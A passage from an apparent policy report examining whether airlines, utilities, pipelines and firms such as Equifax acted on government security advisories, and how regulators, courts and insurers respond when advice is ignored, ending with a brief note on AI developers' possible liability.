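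An airline that stayed out of the Gulf that month may have had reasons other than EASA's bulletin. Where a state had closed its airspace, the airline had no choice, so only its use of open airspace can be evidence of the bulletin's effect. Even there, it might have been obeying a ban by its own government, or an FAA order that applied to it through a code-sharing agreement with an American partner. Insurers can also raise the price of war-risk cover or withdraw it, and their influence is harder to separate from the bulletin's because they may have read it before deciding. The airline could also have been responding to news reports of missile fire.

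The bulletin's details offer a way to isolate its effect. EASA set an exact boundary and minimum altitude, whereas the danger presumably changed more gradually across both. If European airlines flew just south of the boundary but avoided open airspace just north of it, they were probably following EASA's advice. This evidence would be stronger if they began using the southern route only after EASA endorsed it. If they were already flying there, EASA may have drawn the boundary around their existing routes.

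When Israel and Iran exchanged missile strikes in June 2025, EASA issued a public bulletin advising operators to stay well clear of Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan and Lebanon. It withdrew the bulletin a few weeks later, after a ceasefire, while Iran was reopening its airspace in stages. Most carriers were still avoiding direct routes over Iran, according to OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight operators. This suggests that the bulletin had not been their only reason for staying away. However, OPSGROUP did not count flights or name carriers, and EASA had replaced the public bulletins with confidential notes to EU airlines, which may have recommended similar caution.

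On 8 July 2026 EASA let its bulletin on the wider Middle East expire. It kept separate bulletins for Iran, Iraq and Lebanon, where it still judged the risk to be high, and described the risk elsewhere as medium, according to its *Revised conflict zone advisories for Middle East*. If European airlines returned to the Gulf in large numbers just after that date, the change in EASA's advice would be a plausible cause, though ceasefires had also made the region safer. Airlines from outside Europe could serve as a comparison, since most of their flights there were never subject to the recommendation. If they faced similar insurance and national rules but returned weeks before European airlines did, that would be stronger evidence that the bulletin had held European airlines back.

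### Why flight tracks are unusually good evidence

Outsiders can often use flight tracks to see, flight by flight, whether an airline followed security advice, whereas in most industries they have to ask the firm. Tracks are available for airlines that received the advice and airlines that did not. They also cover the months before the advice appeared, so outsiders need not rely on an airline's memory of what it used to do. Surveys like the Board's remain useful for finding out why an airline changed its route, which tracks do not show.

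Aircraft position records are least reliable near conflict zones, where they are most needed. OPSGROUP reported in 2025 that false satellite-navigation signals were still widespread in the Middle East. These signals can make an aircraft miscalculate its position and broadcast the wrong one. An analyst would have to discard or correct the false positions before counting the aircraft that crossed a boundary. Thunderstorms and congestion can also cause small route changes, so the best evidence that advice had an effect would be a lasting change across many flights.

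### When the advice is no longer public

People can use flight tracks to check whether airlines followed advice only if they know what the advice was. On 31 January 2025 EASA let its bulletins on Israel and Iran lapse and replaced them with "Information Notes", which it distributes only to those with a need to know. It again withdrew public bulletins and replaced them with restricted notes in July 2025, and for much of the Middle East in July 2026.

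OPSGROUP objected that the notes were available only to EU-based commercial airlines, aviation authorities and EU agencies, which excluded most business jets and non-EU carriers. It pointed out that the public bulletins, though never binding, had given everyone a common European view of the risk. OPSGROUP called the January withdrawal premature, and five months later Israel and Iran were at war. It runs a public database of airspace warnings, so it has a professional interest in openness, but its complaint has substance. In the Dutch Safety Board's survey, airlines and states outside the EU reported that they used the bulletins for information. The task force that designed the system had also wanted it to protect Europeans who travel on foreign airlines through code-sharing agreements, but the notes cannot help protect those passengers if the airlines cannot read them.

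EASA argues for restricted notes because they can contain more operational background and more detailed recommendations. Airlines had asked for this, telling the Board that public warnings usually left out the reasoning they needed to make decisions. In the Netherlands, officials and airlines discuss confidential threat information in an expert group that met nine times in the year to June 2018. The airlines said in a 2017 review that they had used this information in their risk assessments. The Dutch pilots' union signed the agreement that created the group but has a seat only on its steering committee, so even here pilots are not directly represented when officials explain the threat.

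EASA makes some of what is in the notes public. Its *Updated conflict zone advisories for the Middle East region* (2025) said that the note on Iran recommended considering flights only in daylight. An outsider could therefore check from flight tracks whether European airlines had stopped flying over Iran at night. But OPSGROUP said that the public versions contained no detailed analysis or recommended routes, so an outsider could not tell whether a European airliner crossing western Iran at noon was following EASA's advice.

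## Grid and pipeline warnings that were followed by orders

Outsiders can check from flight tracks whether an airline followed advice, but they have no comparable record of how a power company runs its control systems. Officials who want to know whether a power company acted on a warning therefore have to ask the company or inspect it. US officials asked electric utilities twice, in 2008 about a single warning and in 2013 about a mix of compulsory and voluntary measures.

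### The Aurora experiment and the 2007 advisory

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security had Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, analyse whether hackers could physically damage the electricity grid. In this work, known as Aurora, researchers showed that an intruder who reached a generator's control system could severely damage the machine by throwing it out of step with the grid's alternating current. This account comes from a 2013 review of grid security by Representative Edward Markey's office. News programmes later broadcast a video of a small generator that the researchers had damaged in a test. Utilities can usually restore power within hours or days of an ordinary blackout, but repairing wrecked generators could take months.

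The warning reached utilities through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body whose main members own and operate the grid. A 2005 law lets NERC draft reliability standards, which become compulsory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can reject a draft or tell NERC to write one, but it cannot write or amend a standard. NERC had taken about three years to develop its first cybersecurity standards, and it drafts standards in public, which would have told attackers about the weakness before utilities had fixed it. On 21 June 2007 it instead sent utilities an advisory with countermeasures that government researchers and industry specialists had drawn up. NERC asked utilities to complete the countermeasures that would take longest within 180 days, but they had no legal duty to carry out any of them.

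The number of utilities that received the advisory is unclear. At a September 2008 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008), the subcommittee chairman, Rick Boucher, put the number at 1,800 and later at 1,200. NERC's president, Richard Sergel, said he was uncomfortable with all such figures because NERC by then knew much better than it had in 2007 who should have received the advisory.

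### Thirty interviews

NERC followed up by asking utilities whether their work was "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". FERC considered this too vague because the answers did not show which facilities a utility had protected, how, or why it had left others out. In October 2007 FERC began preparing an order that would have required every utility on NERC's register to supply these details. Four trade associations and other commenters worried that FERC could not keep the answers confidential. In May 2008 FERC's chairman told Congress that, to avoid further delay, FERC had put the order aside and asked a sample of utilities to talk to its staff voluntarily (Kelliher, 2008, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security*).

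FERC's staff chose a stratified sample of large and small utilities from across the 48 contiguous states, including companies that generated power, transmitted it or did both. They started with investor-owned utilities and cooperatives and planned to add publicly owned ones. The interviews began in February 2008, after even the 180-day deadline had passed, and typically lasted six to eight hours. The staff had completed 30 by September.

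Joseph Kelliher told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that seven of the 30 utilities had fully complied with the advisory, and that he believed the other 23 had all taken some of the recommended steps. His written statement, *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats* (Kelliher, 2008), was slightly more cautious, crediting "almost every" utility with progress. FERC judged that only two of the 30 had removed the Aurora threat, because full protection required more than NERC had recommended. At least five utilities had therefore done everything NERC asked and were still vulnerable.

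These results are better evidence than a questionnaire, since FERC's engineers could question each utility about its equipment for most of a day. But the sample was small. If it had been a simple random sample, seven out of 30 would be consistent with a national compliance rate of about 10 to 42 percent. NERC saw no reason to think the sample was unrepresentative, but FERC had not shown it the detailed results or the criteria for adequate protection. Kelliher was also using the results to ask Congress for more authority, which gave him a reason to emphasise what utilities had not done.

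The advisory probably did change what utilities did. The weakness was discovered in a government laboratory, so few utilities would have taken measures specifically against it without being told. This makes it easier to estimate what utilities would have done without a warning than what airlines would have done, since airlines could read about a war in the newspapers. Kelliher thought that cybersecurity was "higher as a result" of the advisory. But some of the progress may have had other causes. By the time of the interviews, the video had been on television, a congressional subcommittee had held a hearing on Aurora, and FERC had approved mandatory cybersecurity standards that would take full effect by 2010. These pressures could have led a utility to tighten its general controls on remote access even without the advisory.

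### What the utilities said in reply

The utilities' main complaint was that the government had told them too little. Barry Lawson of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, a trade group, sat on the NERC committee that first heard about Aurora from the Department of Homeland Security in March 2007. The department gave the committee limited, unclassified information and forbade members to share it. Lawson could not tell his association's key staff or any of its member cooperatives until NERC sent out the advisory three months later, according to NRECA (2008). The advisory listed countermeasures but not the specific technical weakness they were meant to fix. More than a year later, information about that weakness was still classified.

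This left engineers unable to judge which of their machines were at risk. Every utility FERC interviewed asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. Some had wrongly concluded that their equipment was not vulnerable, or had not realized how much of it could communicate with other facilities. Others had left out facilities because they thought they could decide for themselves which ones belonged to the "bulk power system", the high-voltage network that NERC's standards cover. Susan Kelly of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that her members had not been sure what standard they were supposed to meet.

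NERC told the committee that it could not revise the advisory because the federal government had given it no further information about the weakness. The government had a reason for withholding details, since a document explaining the attack to well over a thousand organisations might also have reached an attacker. But it could have briefed a smaller group in detail, as Canadian officials did in March 2007, when they held a confidential briefing for people from energy companies who had security clearances. Participants said the briefing helped them understand the problem and what to do about it. Staff from Idaho National Laboratory also briefed Canadian utilities.

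The Canadian briefing would have made a useful comparison. Canadian and American utilities run parts of the same interconnected grid and both received the advisory, but some Canadian utilities also received a full explanation. If those utilities had protected their equipment more thoroughly than the American ones, missing detail would be a likely reason for the American results. As far as NERC knew, however, no Canadian agency had audited what the utilities did.

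### Was the problem missing detail or missing compulsion?

The best evidence for the utilities' side is that FERC found at least five utilities that had complied but were still vulnerable. An order to carry out the same countermeasures would not have helped them, because they had already done so. Even if a legal requirement had brought all 30 utilities into full compliance, many would still have been unprotected. Utilities would have needed better information whether or not the measures were compulsory.

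The interviewers also found problems that missing detail does not explain. One utility had never changed the factory-set user names and passwords on the computers that controlled its systems, a danger engineers can recognize without classified information. Another reportedly planned to spend ten years on its work. James Langevin, who chaired another House subcommittee that investigated the industry's response, was "surprised and disturbed" by how dismissive many companies were, given the strength of the technical evidence.

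Cost does not seem to have been a serious obstacle either. Exelon, a large investor-owned utility, believed it had complied fully with the advisory "as we were told". Its representative had no dollar figure available but called the expense "relatively minor" across the entire company, even though Exelon had included nuclear stations that the advisory did not cover. A small cooperative might have found the work harder, but Exelon's experience suggests that a willing company could follow the advisory as written.

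Boucher concluded that self-interest alone was not enough to make utilities act. The economics of blackouts support him. The 2003 blackout began when four power lines in northern Ohio brushed against trees, and it left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, at an estimated cost of $6 billion. Most of this loss presumably fell on people other than the owner of the lines, and better information does not shift that loss to the owner.

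Kelliher argued that the two problems were connected, because voluntary alerts tend to be general and leave recipients unsure what to do. This is plausible, since a regulator that intends to fine companies has to define a violation, while one that only gives advice can leave the details to the reader. In the Aurora case, though, secrecy seems a more direct cause of the vagueness than the lack of legal force.

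Compulsory standards can also be vague. Under the cybersecurity standards that FERC approved in January 2008, utilities were to apply "reasonable business judgment" and could skip certain measures if they documented their "acceptance of risk". FERC ordered NERC to remove both phrases, but they remained in force until NERC did so. The standards also protected only the assets that utilities identified as critical, so a utility that identified none could comply with much of the standard by doing very little. In a NERC survey that December, only 31 percent of respondents identified at least one critical asset.

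The evidence suggests that careful utilities stayed vulnerable because the warnings lacked detail, and that others neglected simple precautions because they had little incentive to take them. The interviews cannot show how many of the 23 partly compliant utilities belong in each group. To find out, officials would have needed to give some utilities a fuller explanation, place others under an order, and compare how they responded.

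### Compulsory answers to voluntary advice

In October 2010 NERC issued a new Aurora recommendation with more technical information. It went further than the 2007 advisory by requiring utilities to report their progress to NERC, but it was weaker than an order because the countermeasures were still voluntary.

Compulsory reporting can affect a firm even when there is no penalty for inaction. Somebody has to read the recommendation to answer it, and a manager who has to put "no action" in writing may prefer to approve the work. The regulator also learns from the answers where the advice has failed. FERC lacked this information in 2007, when it had to choose between NERC's three-word survey and months of interviews. But a utility can write a reassuring report without changing much, and a distant regulator may not notice.

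Survey answers from 2013 suggest that more utilities had acted on Aurora by then. Of the 26 that gave Markey's office a usable answer, 15 said they had taken most or all of the voluntary Aurora measures, whereas FERC had earlier found seven of 30 in full compliance. But the 2013 figure is self-reported and includes utilities that had taken only most of the measures. Utilities had also had five more years to do the work and had received better information. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the apparent improvement came from compulsory reporting.

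### The 2013 survey on Stuxnet

Markey and his fellow Democratic representative Henry Waxman sent 15 questions to more than 150 utilities in January 2013. Some concerned Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacks industrial control systems. NERC had recommended twelve measures against it, five of which also appeared in a compulsory standard. Unlike the Aurora interviews, the survey therefore allows a comparison between compulsory and voluntary measures against the same threat in the same industry.

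| Type of owner | Took all five compulsory measures | Took most or all of the seven voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | 41 of 45 (91%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Municipal and cooperative utilities | 25 of 30 (83%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Federal entities | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |

The gap among investor-owned utilities is striking, especially since the voluntary column has an easier test, which a utility could pass without taking every measure. Markey's office concluded that most utilities complied only with mandatory standards and argued that Congress should give FERC more power.

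More than 60 percent of the utilities replied to the letter, but many skipped the question about voluntary measures. Of the 54 investor-owned utilities that replied, 45 answered the compulsory question and only 19 answered the voluntary one. If those 19 were all among the 45, then 26 utilities answered only the compulsory question. The share of the 45 that had taken most of the voluntary measures would be 9 percent (4 of 45) if none of these 26 had done so, and 67 percent (30 of 45) if all of them had. Even 67 percent is well below 91 percent, so missing answers alone probably do not explain the gap among investor-owned utilities.

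The same calculation for municipal and cooperative utilities gives a maximum of 25 out of 30 for the voluntary measures, which equals their share for the compulsory ones. Their answers therefore do not show that compulsion made any difference, although utilities that did not answer the voluntary question more likely had not acted than had acted without reporting it. The federal figures rest on only eight answers, and the survey counted six regional divisions of the Army Corps of Engineers as separate entities. If Corps headquarters set a common policy for them, the federal answers provide even less independent evidence than their number suggests.

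The survey also makes uptake of the voluntary measures look lower than its detailed answers suggest. Of the 19 investor-owned utilities, six said they had taken none of the measures. Seven said they had taken "some", "several" or those that applied to them, and two gave a specific number, but the 21 percent figure excludes these nine. Markey's office wrote that most utilities that answered its questions on voluntary measures had implemented none of them, but according to its own notes on Stuxnet, only 10 of the 36 respondents said this. Many utilities seem to have chosen which parts of the advice to follow, much as they had with Aurora in 2008.

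Nobody checked the utilities' answers. Admitting to breaking a compulsory standard could lead to a fine, while admitting to ignoring a recommendation risked only embarrassment. Utilities therefore had more reason to exaggerate their compliance with the compulsory measures, which would widen the gap. Some of the replies also look coordinated. Three utilities sent nearly identical text for most of their answers, and the survey staff found 20 instances of utilities borrowing from letters by NERC or trade associations. A few said they had no record of receiving the NERC message in question or did not know which one it was.

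Another problem is that the five compulsory measures may have been more popular from the start. A NERC standard needs at least two-thirds of the weighted votes in an industry ballot, and utilities are more likely to vote for measures that are cheap or that they already take. NERC once used an accelerated procedure to try to make 25 recommended measures on remote access compulsory, and the industry voted down the entire proposal. If the Stuxnet measures went through a similar selection, some of the difference between 91 and 21 percent may reflect the measures themselves rather than their legal force.

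These problems probably do not account for the whole difference among investor-owned utilities, because the difference is large and appears even under generous assumptions about the missing answers. But the survey cannot show that making the seven voluntary measures compulsory would have raised their uptake to 91 percent.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The pipeline industry went from advice to orders much more abruptly. For about a decade TSA, which oversees pipeline as well as airline security, relied on voluntary guidelines for identifying and protecting critical facilities. It could legally issue directives but did not use that power to require cybersecurity measures.

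GAO audited this system in 2018 and found that at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems TSA considered most critical had reported no critical facilities. GAO partly blamed unclear criteria in the guidelines. As with NERC's standards, operators could avoid most of the recommended work by how they classified their own assets. TSA was also poorly equipped to challenge those classifications, because its pipeline security branch had shrunk to the equivalent of one full-time employee in 2014.

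Colonial Pipeline carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals attacked it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Colonial shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers queued for petrol across the Southeast. Colonial's chief executive told senators that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account without multi-factor authentication. Governments had been recommending this precaution for years, so it is hard to argue that Colonial lacked information.

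Before the end of the month, TSA issued a directive requiring operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines, and report any gaps. A second directive in July required specific defences against ransomware. Operators complained that some requirements were too rigid for their equipment, and in 2022 TSA revised the second directive to let them choose how to achieve the required results.

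The audits allow only a limited comparison of practice before and after May 2021, because neither measured the same defences at the same companies in both periods. GAO's 2018 audit, which mainly covered how operators and TSA applied the voluntary guidelines, found serious gaps. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general mainly examined how TSA supervised its directives, and told the agency to improve how it tracked and followed up on operators' compliance. A direct comparison would also have to account for the May 2021 attack, which gave every operator a strong reason to spend money on security.

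### Does advice delay binding rules?

Critics argue that voluntary measures can do harm by making rules seem unnecessary, since officials can cite an advisory as proof that they have responded and companies can cite partial compliance as proof of cooperation. The grid's history gives this argument some support. More than six years after the Aurora work, NERC had still not proposed a standard that directly addressed it, according to Markey's office. The 25 remote-access measures stayed voluntary after the industry rejected them, and only some of them appeared in a later set of standards that NERC expected to take effect by 2016. TSA kept its pipeline guidelines voluntary until an attack disrupted the fuel supply.

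It is harder to show that rules would have come sooner without the advice. NERC's procedure let the industry vote on its own standards, which would have slowed a rule on Aurora with or without an advisory. Congress was also slow. The GRID Act, which would have let FERC order protective measures, cleared a House committee by 47 votes to none and passed the House in 2010, but the Senate did not act on it. Congress did not give the Secretary of Energy emergency powers over the grid until 2015.

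Defenders of advice reply that it prepares the way for rules. An agency can publish recommendations quickly, learn from companies which ones work, and then make the best of them compulsory. The Aurora advisory helped FERC in this way. Its staff checked how utilities had responded and learned that the countermeasures were insufficient and that companies misunderstood which facilities to protect. A rule written in June 2007 would probably have contained the same mistakes, and NERC would have needed much longer to correct them. FERC's findings also strengthened the case for legislation. By September 2008 the main trade associations supported a narrow law to let FERC act in cyber emergencies, although they disagreed with FERC about how likely and how serious a threat had to be before it could act. TSA's first pipeline directive also relied on earlier advice, since it required operators to report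 where they fell short of the voluntary guidelines.

Voluntary advice helps regulators write rules only if someone checks what companies do with it. FERC learned from the Aurora advisory because it spent months interviewing utilities. TSA had voluntary guidelines in place for ten years but too few staff to learn much from them. It issued its directives only after Colonial had shut down its pipeline.

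A forthcoming rule can also weaken advice. Kelliher told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that some utilities had confused the advisory's deadlines with the longer ones in the cybersecurity standards FERC had just approved. They assumed they had years to deal with Aurora, but NERC had asked them to finish within six months.

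## The alert Equifax received, and what courts and regulators do with ignored advice

In March 2017, the government warned Equifax and other companies about a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build web applications. Utilities had complained that the Aurora advisory left out the technical details they needed, but this time the government told companies which software had the flaw and that a free update would fix it. Equifax, one of the three largest American companies that compile credit reports on consumers, told its staff to install the update within 48 hours. They missed one website for more than four months, and attackers used the flaw to steal personal data on about 147 million people.

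### One alert inside one company

The alert came from the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose work CISA later took over. The main dates come from House Oversight Committee staff (2018), GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that later sued Equifax.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
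|---|---|
| 8 March | US-CERT warns of the flaw |
| 9 March | Equifax emails the alert to more than 400 people, with a 48-hour deadline |
| 10 March | Unidentified intruders find the flaw on Equifax's dispute portal and confirm that they can run commands there |
| Mid-March | Equifax scans its network for the flaw and misses the portal; its security team holds a meeting about the flaw |
| 13 May | Attackers begin stealing data |
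| 29 July | Equifax staff notice the intrusion |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the portal offline |

The dispute portal was a website where consumers challenged errors in their credit reports. Equifax's mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have updated the portal never got the email. The scan could have caught the missed update, but according to the FTC, Equifax had configured the scanner badly and had no accurate inventory of which systems ran which software. When it announced its settlement with the company, the FTC also alleged that no one had checked that the responsible employees carried out the order.

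Equifax had therefore received the warning, understood it and decided to act. It failed at implementation, when it had to match a general instruction to particular machines. Uptake had also partly failed earlier, but no one noticed because a list of 400 recipients looked thorough, even though it left out the people who most needed the warning.

Equifax's former chief executive told Congress in October 2017 that an individual had failed to pass on the instruction to install the update, and that the scan had then missed the flaw. One person's mistake is a weak explanation, because people regularly fail to pass on messages, and a company with a reliable inventory or a working scan would have found the portal anyway. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had more broadly failed to modernise its security to match its aggressive growth, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for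 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). After reviewing more than 122,000 pages of documents, the committee's staff called the breach "entirely preventable" in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

A more detailed alert would probably not have helped, since US-CERT could not have known which Equifax server ran the software. An order to install the update might not have helped either. Equifax's own policy already required installation within 48 hours, and managers who relied on the scan would have reported in good faith that they had complied. An effective order would have had to require Equifax to prove that it had checked every system.

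Installing the update within the 48-hour deadline might not have kept the first intruders out, because they found the portal on 10 March and the deadline ran until 11 March. They took no data, and GAO treated the theft that began in May as a separate incident. Meeting the deadline would probably have prevented that theft, unless the first intruders had left themselves another way in.

The alert may have led Equifax to update other systems. Equifax officials told GAO that staff were installing the update on those systems when they overlooked the portal. But the flaw had become public the day before US-CERT issued its alert, so Equifax might have updated them anyway. Equifax could still have truthfully answered yes to a survey asking whether it had acted on the alert.

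After the breach, Equifax said it was introducing a process to confirm that staff had fixed known flaws, and it made its chief information security officer report directly to the chief executive. GAO did not test these changes. As at Pan Am after Lockerbie, top managers became more involved in security after a disaster than they had after a warning.

### How the FTC used the alert

The FTC sued Equifax in July 2019, 22 months after the company disclosed the breach. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2019) relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Safeguards Rule, which requires financial companies to maintain a programme for protecting customers' information. Both had applied to Equifax long before the alert.

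A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Act does not require companies to follow government alerts, but the alert helped the FTC show that Equifax knew of a serious danger and could have removed it with a free update. Equifax's internal email also showed that the company thought 48 hours was a reasonable deadline for installing it.

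Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million: $300 million into a fund for consumers, $175 million to states and territories, and a $100 million penalty to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It would pay as much as $125 million more into the fund if consumers' claims required it. The minimum comes to about $4 for each person whose data the attackers stole. The FTC had no power to impose a civil penalty in such a case. The settlement also required Equifax to test its safeguards and have its board certify every year that the company was complying.

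The $575 million settlement covered more than Equifax's response to the alert. The FTC listed six failures when it explained the case to other businesses, and only two concerned that response. The others included storing passwords in plain text and failing to separate parts of the network, which let the attackers reach dozens of unrelated databases. The two sides agreed on the terms of the FTC's *Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2019), which resolved the dispute without a trial, so no judge decided whether Equifax's response to the alert was illegal.

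The FTC nevertheless told other companies to treat a US-CERT warning "with the utmost seriousness". It had no new legal power over companies that ignored such a warning, but it had shown how it could use the warning against them.

### A legal threat about Log4j

In January 2022 the FTC made this threat before a breach. The previous month, a serious flaw had become public in Log4j, free software that a vast range of other programs use to record activity. Several American and foreign agencies had published a joint advisory recommending immediate fixes, and CISA had ordered federal civilian agencies to install them within days, according to Mintz's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate Log4j Security Vulnerability* (2022), but private companies had received only the advice.

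The FTC (2022) then told companies that failing to "identify and patch" the flaw could violate the FTC Act. It referred them to CISA's guidance for instructions and said it would use its "full legal authority" against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. It also reminded them that Equifax had agreed to pay $700 million, though that was the most Equifax could owe under the settlement.

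Equifax had failed at the "identify" step. A company that had not found the flaw in its systems could not safely assume it was unaffected. Log4j was also hard to find because it was often built into products bought from other companies.

Lawyers noticed the change in tone. Kelley Drye's *FTC Advises Companies to Remediate Log4j Vulnerability* called the warning "unusual" and advised companies that hold consumer information to guard against "foreseeable risks". Inside Privacy's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate the Log4j Vulnerability* said the FTC was hinting at investigations under existing law. Law firms have a commercial reason to publicize legal risks, but their notices also bring a technical warning to company lawyers and directors who would not normally read a CISA advisory.

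It is unknown whether the threat made companies fix Log4j faster. By 4 January many had already been working on the flaw for weeks, and attackers were exploiting it widely. Researchers could have tested the threat's effect by comparing for-profit and non-profit hospitals. Both had access to the December advisory, but the threat applied mainly to for-profit hospitals because the FTC Act generally excludes non-profit organisations. If for-profit hospitals had begun fixing Log4j faster than non-profit ones only after 4 January, the threat would be a likely reason. There seems to be no such published comparison, and no public FTC case against a company specifically for failing to fix Log4j.

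### Foreseeable harm and the duty to prevent it

Private victims can also sue for negligence. They generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. The standard of care is what a reasonable company would have done in the same circumstances. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

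B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts do not usually calculate these quantities, but the formula shows what a warning can change.

Suppose installing an update would cost a company $20,000 in staff time and disruption, and a breach would cause $50 million of damage. If a reasonable company would put the chance of a breach at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the company can justify waiting. Then the government reports that attackers are exploiting the flaw, and a reasonable company would now put the chance at 1 in 100. The expected loss rises to $500,000, which is 25 times the cost of the update, so waiting is no longer reasonable.

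A vague warning changes the estimated probability of harm much less than a specific one does. The July 2001 circular that urged airlines to be alert gave them little reason to think any particular precaution had become more valuable. The US-CERT alert that Equifax received named the software and the fix, so a court could easily identify what a reasonable company would have done.

A duty of care has to come from a statute, a contract or earlier court decisions, and a warning cannot create one, however specific it is. In January 2019 a federal judge in Atlanta let consumers' negligence claims against Equifax proceed, reasoning that the company had a duty if, as alleged, it knew of a foreseeable risk and failed to take reasonable security measures. Four months later the Supreme Court of Georgia rejected a claim against a state agency that had accidentally disclosed personal information, holding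 that the plaintiff had not shown a general duty under Georgia law to protect such data. Under that approach, a company can foresee harm to strangers and still have no duty of care to them.

One of the best-known American negligence cases involved a government warning. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The Weather Bureau's radio forecasts had pointed to worsening winds, but neither tug had a working receiver. The forecasts did not order anyone into port, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable because a careful owner would have made sure its captains could hear them. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Hand, who wrote the opinion, thought that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

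In 2015, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia gave weight to written government advice in a case about the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times, and the company argued that it had no fair notice of what section 5 required. The court disagreed, partly because the FTC had published a guide to data security in 2007. The guide did not say that the law required any particular practice, but the court thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its security might be inadequate.

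These precedents concern a weather forecast and a guide to good practice. It is harder to find a final judgment that a company was negligent chiefly because it ignored a government cybersecurity alert. Large data-breach cases usually settle if they survive a motion to dismiss, so an ignored alert may increase what a company pays without any court explaining how much it mattered.

Shareholders can sue separately. In a complaint published by the law firm BLB&G, Equifax investors alleged that the company's data protection fell below "basic industry standards" and that it routinely failed to address known flaws. Such lawsuits usually depend on whether a company misled investors about its security, so a company that had said nothing reassuring would be harder to sue, even if it had ignored many alerts.

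### Insurers and public buyers

Insurers and customers can act before anyone suffers harm. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy on the grounds that the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a precaution the government had long recommended. The two companies then agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers had asked the manufacturer about the precaution, not about a government advisory, but the question still gave the manufacturer a financial reason to follow the government's advice.

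Another insurer, Chubb, has offered a clause tied more directly to official information. A customer has 45 days to fix a flaw after it appears in the government's National Vulnerability Database. If the flaw remains unfixed after that, the customer bears a growing share of any loss it causes. The database covers far more flaws than CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have exploited. Publication in the database does not legally require private companies to act, but under this clause it starts a contractual deadline. It is unclear how many customers have accepted such clauses or whether those customers fix flaws faster.

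Public buyers have similar leverage. After the breach, the Social Security Administration inspected Equifax against the National Institute of Standards and Technology's controls for moderate-risk systems. One control requires organisations to receive security alerts and advisories from outside bodies and pass them to designated staff, and Equifax had done much of this with the Apache Struts alert. That control doesn't require them to implement anything except directives. A different control requires organisations to repair software flaws, so a buyer has to check both.

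The Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also rewrote contracts to require prompt notice of future breaches, with the deadline in one IRS contract falling from 24 hours to one hour. GAO reported no new clause requiring Equifax to act on government alerts. The IRS also halted a $7.25 million short-term contract with Equifax, but this was a smaller commercial punishment than it appears, because the agency had already chosen a competitor, Experian, for the longer-term work before the breach became public. It had hired Equifax only to cover the gap while Equifax challenged that choice.

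### How far legal pressure reaches

Equifax was an unusually easy target for legal action. The stolen records contained the victims' names, and investigators could trace the theft because the attackers had not erased the system's logs. The FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and almost every state were willing to act. Even so, CBS News reported a year after the disclosure that no federal agency had announced an enforcement action.

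Many companies that ignore a warning will never face these conditions. GAO noted that the FTC cannot routinely examine credit-reporting companies for compliance with the FTC Act and typically has to wait for an incident. A company that left the same Apache Struts flaw open in 2017 but escaped attack would probably have paid nothing. The legal pressure on a company depends on how likely it thinks it is that a breach will happen, that investigators will discover how, and that somebody will sue. If each has a one in three chance, the company will expect to face a claim for about one in 27 ignored warnings.

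Using alerts as evidence could also have unwelcome effects. Equifax's email to 400 people helped the FTC prove what the company knew, so a cautious lawyer might prefer fewer written discussions of warnings. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, a company cannot necessarily escape liability by avoiding the warnings themselves. A company might instead circulate every alert widely to show that it took them seriously, which would create more paperwork without ensuring that anyone fixed the flaw.

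If an AI developer ignored an alert about ordinary software and thieves then took its customers' data, the FTC could make a case much like the one it brought against Equifax. The developer's liability is much less clear when the government warns that criminals could misuse an AI model. A victim would have to show that the developer owed a duty to strangers, that the model contributed materially to the crime, and that the recommended safeguard would have prevented it. The criminal's own decision comes between the developer and the harm, and the evidence may be in private conversations with the model. If the main loss is the developer's own, as with distillation, there may be no outside victim who could sue.

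No court decision or statute from 2025 or 2026 appears to give government threat assessments comparable weight against AI developers, but some new state laws give weight to voluntary standards. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and explain how they incorporate national and international standards. The state can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework. If a developer's framework promised to act on government warnings, the state could therefore seek penalties for ignoring them, but the law does not require such a promise.

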